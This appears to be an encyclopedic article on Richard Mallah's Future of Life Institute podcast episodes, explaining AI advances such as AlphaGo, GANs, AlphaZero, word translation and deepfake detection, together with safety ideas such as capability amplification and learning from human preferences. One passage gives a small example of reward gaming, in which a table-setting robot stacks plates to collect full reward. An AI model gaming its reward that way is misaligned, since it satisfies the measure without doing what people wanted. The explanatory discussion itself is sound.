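# Richard Mallah's Future of Life Institute podcast episodes on AI progress and safety

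## Who Richard Mallah is and which episodes he appeared in

Richard Mallah is a machine learning specialist who works on the safety of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Between December 2016 and January 2018, while he was director of AI projects at the Future of Life Institute (FLI), he spoke on at least four episodes of its podcast. FLI is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from powerful technologies such as AI and nuclear weapons. In two of the episodes, Mallah and a guest researcher reviewed the past year's technical advances in AI. In the other two, FLI's team looked back on its own year, and Mallah talked mainly about AI safety research. Ariel Conn, FLI's director of media and communications, led all four episodes.

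Mallah came to AI safety from industry. According to CARMA, the Center for AI Risk Management and Alignment, which he founded and runs, he has worked in machine learning for over twenty years, headed enterprise risk management systems at the asset manager BlackRock during the financial crisis, and joined FLI in 2014. He still works at FLI part-time as principal AI safety strategist. He also had commercial jobs during the podcast years. In January 2018 he was head of AI research and development at Avrio AI, a recruiting automation firm, and chief data science officer of MarketMuse, a content marketing planning company he had co-founded. The examples he picks often involve language, which fits a career spent partly on software for analysing text.

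### The four episodes

- 30 December 2016, team review. In the Future of Life Institute's *FLI 2016* (2016), Mallah, Conn and six colleagues name their highlights of the year and their hopes for the next one.
- 31 January 2017, conversation. Conn (2017), in *AI Breakthroughs with Ian Goodfellow and Richard Mallah*, talks with the two men about the advances of 2016. Goodfellow was then a research scientist at OpenAI. He had invented the generative adversarial network, in which one network produces artificial examples, such as images, and another tries to tell them from real ones.
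- 21 December 2017, team review. The Future of Life Institute's *Beneficial AI and Existential Hope in 2018* (2017) has ten speakers, Mallah and Conn included.
- 31 January 2018, conversation. In the Future of Life Institute's *Top AI Breakthroughs and Challenges of 2017* (2018), the guest beside Mallah is Chelsea Finn, then a PhD student at the University of California, Berkeley, who worked on learning algorithms for robots.

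For the 2016 team review, Conn interviewed FLI's founders and staff over a couple of weeks, then arranged short excerpts by theme and joined them with her own narration. The 2017 review has the same form. Mallah speaks briefly four times in the first, after introducing himself, and three times in the second, between colleagues who talk about nuclear disarmament, autonomous weapons or the translation of FLI's website. Nobody asks him a follow-up question, so he gives little of the argument behind his views on safety research.

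In the two conversations, the speakers question each other. When Conn asks Mallah in 2017 what a neural network is, Mallah refers the question to Goodfellow, who had written the textbook on the subject. In 2018, Mallah asks Finn for an example of a controversial remedy for bias in machine learning, and Conn asks both guests to explain a translation method again without the words "vector spaces". Mallah replies that this is difficult because the idea is geometric.

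The way topics were chosen also changed between the two years. In the 2017 conversation, Conn first asked for a short history of AI. She then picked two headline stories from 2016, a victory at the board game Go and Google's new translation system, and asked her guests what else had mattered that year. In 2018 Mallah and Finn chose the topics, so that list is better evidence of what they thought important. Most of their choices were technical advances that the general press had passed over, and Conn noted one exception, the game-playing program AlphaZero.

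After that, the annual review had other guests. On 31 January 2019 the Future of Life Institute released *AI Breakthroughs and Challenges in 2018 with David Krueger and Roman Yampolskiy*, in which Conn interviewed Krueger, a doctoral student at the University of Montreal, and Yampolskiy, a professor at the University of Louisville. Mallah was not one of the six guests in *Existential Hope in 2019 and Beyond* (Future of Life Institute, 2018). He is also not among the staff introduced in *Existential Hope in 2020 and Beyond with the FLI Team* (Future of Life Institute, 2019), or among the speakers listed for the January 2021 team episode (Future of Life Institute, 2021).

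### Basic terms

Most of the advances in these episodes involve neural networks, which are programs made of many simple connected units. Each unit multiplies each number it receives from other units by a connection strength (a "weight"), adds up the results and passes on a number that depends on the total. Goodfellow explained the idea to Conn by comparing it to the brain, where each neuron responds to a pattern in its input and a long chain of neurons can respond to something as specific as a picture of one celebrity. Neural networks use the same principle but are not designed to copy the brain exactly. A network with many successive layers of units is called "deep", which is where the term "deep learning" comes from.

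Nobody sets the weights by hand. The programmer writes down a formula, the loss L(w), that measures how badly the network performs with its present weights w, and the computer then lowers the loss in small steps. Goodfellow compared this to finding the bottom of a valley: look at the patch of ground underfoot, work out which way is steepest downhill, take a step, and repeat. In symbols, each step replaces w with

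w − η∇L(w),

where ∇L(w) lists how steeply the loss rises with each weight, and η is a small number that sets the length of the step. This is gradient descent, which Goodfellow traced back at least to the mathematician Augustin Cauchy in the 1840s. The difficulty in a large network is to find the downhill direction for every weight at once. Backpropagation, an algorithm that researchers first put to a serious test in the 1980s, does that piece of calculus.

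The kinds of machine learning differ in where the measure of success comes from. In supervised learning, people provide it by labelling each example with the right answer, such as "dog" or "cat" for a photograph. Labelling takes a lot of work. Goodfellow had helped build a system at Google that read street numbers in photographs as accurately as a person, and training it took more than 10 million labelled images. He remarked that a child gets the idea from a few numbers in kindergarten.

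In unsupervised learning, the system gets data without labels and must find the structure in it, for instance by predicting a hidden part of the data from the rest. Mallah said that the world does not come with "little sticky notes on things around the house saying what they are", so a system that could learn from unlabelled material would have far more to learn from. Speakers sometimes use the term loosely. In the Future of Life Institute's 2018 conversation, Finn connected it with AlphaZero, which learned chess, shogi and Go without any human examples. Under the stricter usage, AlphaZero is an example of reinforcement learning, because it learns from the results of games, which are determined by the rules.

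Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The system observes a situation, takes an action and receives a number, the reward. It then adjusts its policy, the rule by which it picks actions, to collect as much reward as it can over time. The rule that produces the number is called a reward function. For a board game, it can simply give 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. For a video game, it can use the score on the screen. Finn said in 2018 that a robot setting a table, or a program holding a conversation, has no such score to go by. Somebody has to write a reward function for the task, or the system has to work out what people want from their reactions. A badly written reward function causes trouble because the system learns to do whatever earns reward. A robot that earned a point for every plate on the table could stack them all at one end and still get full reward.

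The table-setting robot is a small example of value alignment, the problem of making an AI system's goals and decisions fit what people want or judge to be right. Lucas Perry, a project coordinator at the Future of Life Institute (FLI), defined it in the institute's 2017 team review as bringing an AI's actions, goals and intentions into accordance with "what is deemed to be the good" or with human values and preferences. These two standards can conflict, because people can want things they would not call good. People also disagree about both. Meia Chita-Tegmark, a psychologist and co-founder of FLI, raised this disagreement in the same episode when she asked whose values an AI should have and who gets left out of the decision.

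Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do most of the intellectual tasks people can do. Mallah (2015), in *The Top A.I. Breakthroughs of 2015*, defined it a little differently, as a single program that can learn and act in completely different domains at the same time and carry skills from one to another. His example was a program that learns to make cookies and is then better at making brownies. This definition requires breadth and transfer but not human-level performance, so in principle a system could meet it while performing poorly at every task.

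### The written review of 2015

Mallah published that article on FLI's website on 29 December 2015, a year before the first of the podcasts. It follows much the same plan as the later conversations, with a handful of advances in everyday language and some expectations for the coming year at the end. He warned readers that his descriptions would sound heavily anthropomorphic and that the systems mostly do not work the way human thought does. The warning is worth keeping in mind with headings like these. He sorted the year's biggest developments into five "categories of intelligence":

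- Abstracting across environments: Parisotto, Ba and Salakhutdinov trained one network to play several Atari games, and it learned new games faster because of what it had kept from the old ones.
- Intuitive concept understanding: Salakhutdinov, Tenenbaum and Lake built a system that saw a written symbol once and could then draw variations that nobody could tell from human ones.
- Creative abstract thought: a program at Tufts University arrived at a theory of how flatworms regenerate body parts, a question that had been open for a century.
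- Dreaming up visions: a team from New York University and Facebook generated new photographs with adversarial networks, the technique that Goodfellow had invented.
- Agile and dexterous fine motor skills: robots at Berkeley learned by practice to screw caps on bottles and to pull out a nail with the back of a hammer.

Mallah's list leans towards results that a lay reader can picture. He wrote that he had left out more basic discoveries because they were still in their early days, though he fully expected some of them to prove "more revolutionary than any of the above". He did not name them, so nobody can check his prediction.

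At the end, Mallah made seven forecasts for 2016, the boldest of which was "an AI finally dominating the game of Go". Go offers far more possible moves per turn than chess, and no program had yet beaten a top professional. The forecast came true within eleven weeks. Between 9 and 15 March 2016, AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind that combined neural networks with search, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, by four games to one. Conn said in January 2017 that most AI researchers had thought such a win was still quite a few years away.

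Mallah's forecast was bold compared with that opinion, but less bold given that AlphaGo had already beaten a professional. In October 2015 it won five games out of five against Fan Hui, the European champion, and DeepMind did not announce the result until 27 January 2016, four weeks after Mallah's article came out. Nothing in the article suggests that he knew. He did see some work before publication, since he mentions impressive high-resolution images he had been shown "offline", but that remark concerns image generation. Even someone who knew about the Fan Hui match could reasonably have doubted that the program would beat Lee, a much stronger player. Mallah deserves credit for getting the year right, but he gave no probability, so it is hard to say how confident he was.

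Of the other six forecasts, only "higher-resolution dreaming" clearly came true in 2016. Mallah told Conn in the January 2017 interview that systems that draw a picture from a sentence had gone in a year from fuzzy images of 16×16 or perhaps 32×32 pixels to crisp ones of about 256×256, at least 64 times as many pixels. His forecast of "impressive dialogue systems" was too early, since in the same interview he still expected more capable conversational agents in "the coming year and many years". He had also hoped for better integration of symbolic knowledge (explicit facts and rules) with subsymbolic knowledge (spread across a network's weights). A year later he reported some progress and called this integration "a big, open area". He had forecast high-quality video summaries too, but the video systems he described in 2017 generated extra frames, and he considered them relatively primitive.

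Two of Mallah's forecasts are too vague to score. "More radical deep architectures" might cover the networks of over a thousand layers that Goodfellow said researchers were often training by January 2017. But Goodfellow also thought that the networks of 2017 looked more like those of the 1980s than like those of 2011, which does not sound very radical. Almost any improvement would satisfy the forecast of deep learning in "more elaborate" robotic planning and motor control. Two years after Mallah wrote it, Finn thought robotics still had "a long way to go" before it was useful for a range of complex tasks.

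## The January 2017 episode with Ian Goodfellow

Conn's first question about 2016 was about AlphaGo, the Go program whose success Mallah had forecast a year earlier. Goodfellow explained that Go has far too many possible lines of play for a program to check them all, so it needs something like a strong player's feel for a position. Mallah then described how DeepMind provided this with two networks. A "policy" network picks out moves worth considering, and a "value" network estimates how likely the program is to win from a given position. A partly random search uses both to explore lines of play.

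### How AlphaGo works

DeepMind's own account is Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*. A Go position allows about 250 moves and a game lasts about 150, which gives roughly 250¹⁵⁰ (about 10³⁶⁰) possible sequences. For chess the figure is about 35⁸⁰, or 10¹²³. The policy network reduces the number of moves to consider at each turn, and the value network reduces how far ahead the program has to look. DeepMind trained them in stages:

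- Imitation: a 13-layer policy network learned to predict experts' moves from 30 million positions on an online Go server. It predicted 57.0% of moves correctly, against 44.4% for the best earlier system.
- Self-play: a copy of that network played against earlier versions of itself, with a reward that depended only on who won. It ended up beating the imitation network in more than 80% of their games.
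- Evaluation: the value network learned to predict who would win a self-play game. When DeepMind trained it on complete human games it simply memorised the results, because neighbouring positions in a game are nearly identical. The team therefore used 30 million positions, each from a different self-play game.

During a match, AlphaGo builds up a tree of possible continuations. At each position s in the tree it follows the move a with the highest value of

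Q(s,a) + u(s,a), where u(s,a) ∝ P(s,a) / (1 + N(s,a)).

Q is the average result the search has found for that move, P is the probability the policy network gives it, and N is the number of times the search has tried it. At first the bonus u steers the search towards moves an expert might play. The bonus shrinks each time the search tries the move, so the search gradually stops choosing moves that keep giving bad results. When the search reaches a new position, the program gets an estimate from the value network and also plays one very fast game to the end. It combines the two scores and passes the result back up the tree. Finally it plays the move it has tried most often.

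Mallah left out those fast games, and Goodfellow overstated the difficulty when he said that it was "not even remotely possible" to simulate many games of Go and see how they would go. Programs before AlphaGo had reached strong amateur level by doing this, and Silver and colleagues found that AlphaGo played best when it gave the fast games and the value network equal weight. No computer can search Go exhaustively, however. Mallah's comparison with Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov, was sound. AlphaGo evaluated thousands of times fewer positions in its match against Fan Hui than Deep Blue had against Kasparov. Running on a single machine, it also won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs.

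Goodfellow thought that AlphaGo marked a change in the field. From 2012 to 2015, he said, the exciting results came from networks that copied a human ability, such as labelling photographs. In 2016, breakthroughs began to involve exceeding human ability. He traced the idea of self-play to a checkers program that Arthur Samuel wrote in 1959. His description fits deep learning in those years better than AI in general, since programs had already surpassed people at chess, checkers, backgammon and Scrabble. AlphaGo also still relied on imitation. In its search, the network trained on human moves worked better than the stronger one trained by self-play, presumably because people consider a wider range of promising moves.

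### Generative adversarial networks

Mallah pointed out that self-play is a little like a generative adversarial network (GAN), because both pit components against each other. Goodfellow compared one of the two networks to an art critic. The original paper, Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, has counterfeiters and police instead. The generator G turns a list of random numbers z into an image G(z). The discriminator D looks at an image x and gives the probability D(x) that it came from the real training data. Both networks train on a single formula:

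min over G, max over D: V(D,G) = E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))].

E stands for an average, over real images in the first term and over random inputs in the second. V is high when D gives real images a probability near 1 and artificial ones a probability near 0. Training pushes D to raise V and G to lower it, in rounds:

1. The computer takes a batch of real images and has G produce a batch of artificial ones.
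2. It changes D's weights by a small step that raises V.
3. It has G produce a fresh batch and changes G's weights by a small step that lowers V. Backpropagation runs through D into G, so the step reflects which changes to the images would have made D more likely to accept them.

Training can stall early on because the first artificial images are so crude that D rejects them with near certainty. The second term is then almost flat, so G gets very little gradient to learn from. Goodfellow and colleagues avoided this by training G to maximise log D(G(z)) instead.

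For any fixed generator, the best possible discriminator is

D*(x) = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_g(x)),

where p_data(x) and p_g(x) are the probabilities of the image x among real and generated images. If the generator reproduces the real distribution exactly, D* is ½ everywhere and the discriminator can only guess. The proof that training gets there assumes that each player can adjust its whole strategy directly. In practice the players are neural networks that change only through their weights, and Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) acknowledges that the result does not carry over to them. Training can also go wrong in a particular way, with G turning many different inputs into nearly the same picture.

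The comparison with AlphaGo is therefore limited. A Go program that beats its earlier versions has become better at winning, as defined by the rules of Go. A generator is trained only to produce outputs that resemble the training data, so one that fools its discriminator has become better at that imitation.

### Pictures from sentences and candidate drugs

Mallah thought the applications closest to commercial use were conditional models, which generate output to match a given input. In a conditional GAN, both networks also receive a description c, so they become G(z,c) and D(x,c). Mallah listed systems that coloured black-and-white photographs, turned sketches into near-photographs, or drew a picture from a sentence. Goodfellow's example was WaveNet, a speech generator from DeepMind that is conditional but not a GAN. Its output sounded very realistic, but Goodfellow recalled that it needed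 two minutes to produce one second of audio.

Goodfellow considered drawing from a sentence much harder than captioning a photograph. The word "car" may be enough for a caption, but a picture also needs the paint, the reflections and the road. The 256×256 pictures that Mallah mentioned match those in *StackGAN* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2016), which came out a month before the interview. An earlier system had produced 64×64 pictures, but simply adding layers to it to make larger ones produced nonsense. *StackGAN* instead used one GAN to draw a 64×64 sketch with rough shapes and colours, and a second that used the sentence again to correct the sketch and add detail at 256×256. The discriminator was also trained to reject real photographs paired with the wrong sentence, so generated pictures had to match the sentence as well as look realistic.

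Two of the three image collections that Zhang and colleagues used contained only birds (11,788 photographs) or only flowers (8,189). The third had varied everyday scenes. Mallah's phrase "text into photos" was true in 2017 mostly of narrow subjects. Diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step, have since taken text-to-image generation further than GANs did and now dominate it.

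The guests were also excited about drug discovery. Mallah said that a related kind of network had generated "new molecular fingerprints" for cancer research. He was referring to *The cornucopia of meaningful leads* (Kadurin, Aliper and colleagues, 2016), from Insilico Medicine and its partners. A fingerprint is a list of 166 yes-or-no answers about a molecule's structure. The network learned to compress a fingerprint and a concentration into five numbers, and to rebuild the originals from them. One of the five numbers represented how strongly the compound slowed the growth of tumour cells. The network trained on 6,252 compounds already tested on a line of breast cancer cells. The researchers then drew 640 random sets of five numbers, with the growth number set to favour inhibition, and decoded them into fingerprints and concentrations. They kept the 32 results with low predicted concentrations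 and searched 72 million known compounds for the closest matches, which gave 69 candidates.

Goodfellow cautioned that such a model, given ten molecules that people like, will supply as many similar ones as they want, when they would really like better ones. Asking for a low effective concentration only partly solved this. The results support his point. Several of the 69 candidates were already known anticancer agents, and many were anthracyclines, a long-established family of chemotherapy drugs. Kadurin and colleagues took this as a sign that the method worked, which is reasonable for a proof of concept, and called for laboratory tests of the remaining candidates. But every candidate came from an existing catalogue. Mallah's "fingerprints" was the more accurate word, since the network had not designed a molecule that anyone could make.

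### Faked media

When Conn asked towards the end if either guest had anything to add, Mallah said that automatic detection of fake news, audio, images and video would be important in the coming year. He expected video generators to improve, and Adobe had already demonstrated a tool that could speak any typed sentence in a chosen person's voice. Some researchers were working on detection, he said, "but I think more need to be". He considered it an open question whether the technology of the time could recognise a false news story from its text alone.

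Goodfellow doubted that software would have to understand a story to identify it as fake news. An email filter relies on clues such as the sender, which it can link statistically to what people mark as spam, rather than reasoning about whether someone wants an advertisement for Viagra. Fake news spreads through social networks in a similar way to spam, so a platform could put warning labels on websites known for it. He said better policies could do a lot without any advance in AI. Finn also warned about faked media in the Future of Life Institute's review a year later.

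Mallah was right about where generation was heading, and detection has fallen behind. In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) tested people and software on silent five-second clips of one person speaking, 271 of them real and 2,420 made by seven recent video generators. People labeled 52.6% of the fakes and 24.0% of the real clips as fake. The researchers call the first figure close to chance, but it is higher than the second, so people could still tell the difference to some extent. On two other recent collections of fakes, people had caught 74.5% and 69.8%.

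The software did worse. The usual score, AUROC, is the chance that a detector rates a random fake as more suspicious than a random real clip, so 50% is no better than guessing.

| Detector | Score on an earlier test | Score on DF26 |
|---|---|---|
| DFD-FCG | 94.3% | 49.8% |
| PwTF-DVD | 92.3% | 63.1% |
| GenD-PE | 89.9% | 69.7% |

GenD-PE had the highest DF26 score of the nine detectors. DFD-FCG scored only 34.5% on clips from commercial generators, so it usually rated the real footage as more likely to be fake. All nine were trained on an older collection of manipulated faces, and Shykula and colleagues did not retrain them on the new clips. The test therefore measures how well detectors work on generators they were not trained on, which is the problem a platform faces each time a new generator comes out.

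Commercial services had the best typical results when Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues (2026) ran 36 detectors on 100 deliberately difficult images in *VendorBench-100*. General-purpose AI models that can read images came next, and free detectors came last. The accuracy figures need care because 79 of the images were fake, so a program that always answered "fake" would have scored 79% without telling real images from fake ones. According to *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026), detectors of every kind struggled with fakes that circulated on social media in 2024, and no commercial system reached 90% accuracy on them.

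Some current alternatives resemble Goodfellow's suggestion in that they look at where a file comes from. Content Credentials attach a signed record of origin to a file, and watermarks such as Google's SynthID put a hidden signal into a generator's output. Deshmukh and colleagues point out that both depend on voluntary adoption and do nothing about unmarked material. Platforms have also kept building detectors. In November 2026 TikTok launched one worldwide for public figures, ahead of European elections in 2027, according to CP24's *TikTok launches tool to help public figures detect deepfakes globally* (2026).

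### Learning to learn, and learning from one example

When Conn asked about less obvious uses of AI, Goodfellow mentioned a paper in which a neural network designed other neural networks. Mallah said it was one of a group of papers on "learning to learn" from Google Brain, MIT, OpenAI and others. He said the idea was older, but 2016 was the first year it had produced network designs better than human ones "for certain types of problems".

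*Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* (Zoph and Le, 2016) describes the Google Brain experiment. A controller network designs another network one choice at a time, such as the size and number of filters in each layer. The computer builds that network, trains it on 45,000 small labelled pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard collection, and measures its accuracy on 5,000 others. That accuracy sets the controller's reward. Reinforcement learning then makes the choices behind accurate designs more likely, and the process repeats. The controller produced 12,800 designs, with 800 networks training at once on 800 graphics processors.

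On the final test, the best design misclassified 3.65% of pictures. That was 0.09 percentage points better than the previous best network of a similar design, but Zoph and Le also list a much deeper human design, with 190 layers, that reached 3.46%. The controller's picture network was therefore comparable to human designs but did not beat the best of them. Mallah's claim holds better for language. The controller designed a component for predicting the next word in a text, and a model using it reached a perplexity of 62.4, 3.6 lower than the previous record. Perplexity is roughly the number of words a model is choosing between, so lower is better.

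The search also required a lot of computation. *Neural Architecture Search* (2018), a survey of the field, reports that it took three to four weeks on the 800 processors, or between 400,000 and 540,000 processor-hours. Researchers soon found methods that needed much less computation.

Mallah himself added one-shot learning, in which a system learns a new category from a single example, to the year's list. He pointed to a DeepMind paper from June 2016, *Matching Networks for One Shot Learning* (Vinyals, Blundell and colleagues, 2016). Its system receives a few labelled examples and an unlabelled picture, measures how similar the picture is to each example, and predicts the picture's label from the examples' labels, giving more weight to the more similar examples. DeepMind trained it on thousands of small exercises, each with different categories, so that training resembled the test. When sorting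 handwritten characters it had never seen into 20 classes, with one example of each, it got 93.8% right, compared with 88.0% for the best competing method. On a harder set of photographs with five classes, it got 46.6% right, compared with 20% for guessing.

The system still needed earlier training on 1,200 other characters, and Vinyals and colleagues warn that it fails when new categories are too different from the old ones. Mallah allowed for this reliance on earlier training when he spoke of learning from very little data on the basis of "general background knowledge".

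Goodfellow also pointed to advances in machine translation. Google's new system had closed slightly more than half of the quality gap between older software and human translators, and it could translate between two languages without having seen any sentences translated directly from one to the other. He was also excited about machine learning security, the study of how attackers fool AI systems, for instance with coloured glasses that defeat face recognition. He saw it as a concrete way to start working on the harder problems of controlling AI.

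### Jobs, generality and the 200 safety techniques

Conn then asked what worried them, and Goodfellow named employment. He said automation already seemed to be concentrating wealth, and that automating jobs that millions of people do could create very many losers and a few people who "win big". Mallah shared that concern and was also "slightly concerned with the speed at which we're approaching additional generality", meaning systems that handle many kinds of tasks, including some they have hardly seen before. Goodfellow had just spoken enthusiastically about one such project, OpenAI's Universe software, which let a single agent play many different computer games through the keyboard and mouse. He hoped to see agents that could play any racing game after trying a few.

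For Mallah, this raised the question of where to draw a line past which developers "should strictly implement all of the 200 different types of safety techniques" that he and others could list. His map of safety research shows what he had in mind. He did not think AI had reached that line, which was reasonable given the systems he had just been discussing. AlphaGo played one game, and the best picture generators drew mainly birds and flowers. But he did not say what would count as reaching the line, or who would enforce the rule.

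Mallah had imagined a single threshold based on generality, beyond which every technique would be required. Developers have since set their own thresholds, mostly for particular dangers. OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* rates models separately for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and speeding up AI research. A "High" rating requires adequate safeguards before release, and a "Critical" rating also requires them during development. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stricter protections with its model Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people make biological or chemical weapons. Under these schemes, a very general model can stay below every threshold if it is poor at dangerous tasks, and each threshold triggers measures against one danger.

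## The January 2018 episode with Chelsea Finn

Conn opened the next year's conversation with AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo. Finn explained that, unlike AlphaGo, it learned entirely by self-play. Mallah was more interested in how closely the training method resembled a proposal from AI safety research. Much of the conversation then dealt with how a system can learn what people want when, unlike in board games, there is no score to learn from.

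### How AlphaZero trains itself

Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe a single neural network in place of AlphaGo's two. For any position, the network gives a probability p for each move and an estimate v of the final result, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. Its weights θ start out random, and training repeats three steps:

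1. Search: p and v guide a tree search from the current position. The search tries promising moves more often, and the share of visits each move gets becomes a second set of probabilities, π.
2. Play: the program picks moves for both sides from π until the game ends. The rules then give the result z, which is −1, 0 or 1.
3. Learning: gradient descent adjusts the weights to lower the loss l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖².

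The first term of the loss is small when the network predicted the result well. The second is small when the network's move probabilities match the search's, and the third discourages large weights. Suppose the network gives a move a probability of 0.1, but the search finds that the move leads to strong positions and spends 60% of its visits on it. Training then raises the network's probability towards 0.6. The next search starts from a better guess, so it usually finds better moves, which become the network's next target.

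DeepMind tested the result in 100-game matches, with one minute per move. The opponents included Stockfish, a champion chess program, and Elmo, a champion program at shogi, a Japanese relative of chess.

| Game | Opponent | Won | Drawn | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish | 28 | 72 | 0 |
| Shogi | Elmo | 90 | 2 | 8 |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero, after three days' training | 60 | – | 40 |

AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million. It overtook Stockfish after four hours of training, but that training used 5,000 of Google's specialised chips to generate practice games. The Go result is less impressive than it looks, because DeepMind tested AlphaZero against a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days, although it had also trained one for much longer.

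Finn thought AlphaZero's success suggested that removing human input might lead to better AI systems. The matches can't show how much that change contributed, because AlphaZero also had a different network from the original AlphaGo, and its search no longer played fast games to the end.

*Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, credits AlphaZero with first showing that a program can be both general and strong. "General" here describes the algorithm, since DeepMind trained a separate copy for each game and nothing learned in chess carried over to shogi. AlphaZero would therefore not have met Mallah's 2015 definition of general intelligence.

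### Capability amplification

Mallah said that AlphaZero's technique was very similar to what Paul Christiano, a safety researcher at OpenAI, called capability amplification. Christiano had made the same comparison with AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's immediate predecessor, in his October 2017 post *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*. Mallah's description closely follows that post.

Christiano's scheme starts with a weak decision-maker, A, such as a system that answers questions. Calling A many times can produce a better judgement than calling it once. For example, A can break a hard question into parts and answer each one. Training then teaches A to reach the better judgement in a single call, and the process repeats with the improved A. In AlphaGo Zero, the network corresponds to A, and the tree search calls it many times to produce a better judgement.

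Mallah described amplification as a way to make a simple function stronger. Christiano's main interest was safety. Reinforcement learning needs a reward function, and it is unclear where to find one that faithfully tracks what people care about. If each round of amplification preserved a system's alignment with people's goals, many rounds could make the system powerful while keeping it aligned. Christiano wrote that using tree search to pursue a simple real-world goal would not preserve alignment, but letting a well-aligned system think for longer might.

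AlphaGo Zero and amplification work alike, but they get their feedback from different places. A game of Go has a winner even if both players make terrible moves, so the network always has real results to learn from. Charlie Steiner pointed this out in a comment on Christiano's 2019 repost, and Christiano agreed that AlphaGo Zero was "better-grounded" than amplification in general and more likely to be stable. OpenAI explained that AlphaGo Zero's method reinforces an existing training signal, while amplification has to build one from small tasks. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed amplification for tasks too complicated for a person to judge directly.

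The problem that Christiano wanted to solve is also hard to see in Go. AlexMennen (2018) observed in *A comment on the IDA-AlphaGoZero metaphor* that people measure a Go program's success on a single axis, without separating its capability from its alignment. A program that gets better at winning automatically does more of what its makers want, so success at Go is little evidence of whether amplification would preserve a system's goals elsewhere.

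Conn asked what it would take to move from strict rules to the messier real world. Finn answered that a computer can simulate a game perfectly and so supply "many, many lifetimes of data". A robotics laboratory has a limited number of robots, a hospital has a limited number of patients, and failures in either place are costly. Mallah named three intermediate steps:

- Partial observability: some of the situation is hidden, like the other players' cards in poker.
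- Randomness: the same action can have different results, as in a game with dice.
- Continuity: situations and actions vary smoothly, like the angle of a steering wheel, instead of coming from a fixed list.

These choices made sense because AlphaZero's search requires the current position and the result of each move, and its network assigns a separate probability to every possible move. Mallah expected progress on all three wherever a simulation was available. He did not list the missing score, which Finn brought up later in the conversation.

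### Translating words without a dictionary

At the end of the January 2017 interview, Mallah had told Conn that he expected "more focus on unsupervised learning" that year. *Word Translation Without Parallel Data* (Conneau, Lample and colleagues, 2017) supported his prediction. It showed how to produce bilingual dictionaries from Wikipedia articles in each language without giving the system any translated words or sentences. Finn said she had seen similar unsupervised work outside translation.

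The method treats each word as a point with 300 coordinates. A program works out the coordinates from the contexts in which the word appears, so words with similar uses end up close together. Researchers noticed in 2013 that the points form similar shapes in different languages. Mallah told Conn that the system rotates one set of shapes until it matches the other.

An invented example with two coordinates shows how this works. A quarter turn anticlockwise moves the point (x, y) to (−y, x).

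| English word | Position | After the turn | Spanish word at that position |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | (3, 1) | (−1, 3) | gato |
| dog | (2, 1) | (−1, 2) | perro |
| car | (0, −2) | (2, 0) | coche |

No other rotation puts all three English points on Spanish ones, so a program can find the right rotation without knowing that "gato" means "cat". It can then use that rotation to translate other words. If "horse" is at (3, 2), the rotation moves it to (−2, 3). The nearest Spanish word might be "caballo" at (−2.1, 2.9), which the program would choose as the translation.

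Real clouds match only roughly, so Conneau and colleagues found the rotation W in stages. First, as in a GAN, they trained a discriminator to tell rotated English points from Spanish ones, while adjusting W to make them harder to tell apart. They then collected pairs of common words that were each other's nearest neighbours and used them as a dictionary. With the positions of the paired words in the columns of X and Y, they chose the W that minimises ‖WX − Y‖, which is exactly UVᵀ, where UΣVᵀ is the singular value decomposition of YXᵀ. Finally, they lowered the similarity scores of words in crowded regions, which would otherwise come up as the translation of too many other words.

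The test was to translate 1,500 words for each language pair, choosing each translation from 200,000 candidates. The supervised version learned its rotation from a dictionary of 5,000 words.

| From English to | Correct without a dictionary | Correct with a dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 81.7% | 81.4% |
| French | 82.3% | 81.1% |
| German | 74.0% | 73.5% |
| Italian (different test words) | 66.2% | 63.7% |
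| Russian | 44.0% | 51.7% |
| Chinese | 32.5% | 42.7% |

Mallah was right that the method beat supervised approaches "in some cases", though the margins were small and the languages were closely related. His comparison with the universal translator in *Star Trek* went too far, because the system translates single words. When Conneau and colleagues used it to translate Esperanto sentences word by word, it preserved most of the meaning but translated "mi" ("I") as "sorry".

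The method also needs similar texts in both languages. English–Italian accuracy was only 45.1% with other web text instead of Wikipedia, and Conneau and colleagues attributed most of Wikipedia's advantage to the texts themselves. Søgaard, Ruder and Vulić found in *On the Limitations of Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction* (2018) that the method did much worse when the two collections covered different subject areas, and on some languages with many word forms. Starting from words spelled identically in both languages made it more reliable, but this would not work for two languages with no shared spellings.

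### Learning from human preferences

Both guests had chosen the same two safety papers, and both papers deal with rewards that are hard to write down. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, had people compare short video clips of a system's behaviour. Mallah likened this to an optometrist asking which of two lenses looks better. Three processes run at the same time:

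1. The system acts in its environment, and reinforcement learning adjusts its policy to collect as much predicted reward as possible.
2. A person watches two clips, each one to two seconds long, and says which is better, that they are equally good, or that it is impossible to compare them.
3. A second neural network, the reward predictor, learns to score behaviour in a way that explains the person's choices.

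To connect scores with choices, the method adds up the predicted reward over each clip. If the totals are R₁ and R₂, the probability that the person prefers the first clip is

P(1 preferred to 2) = e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂).

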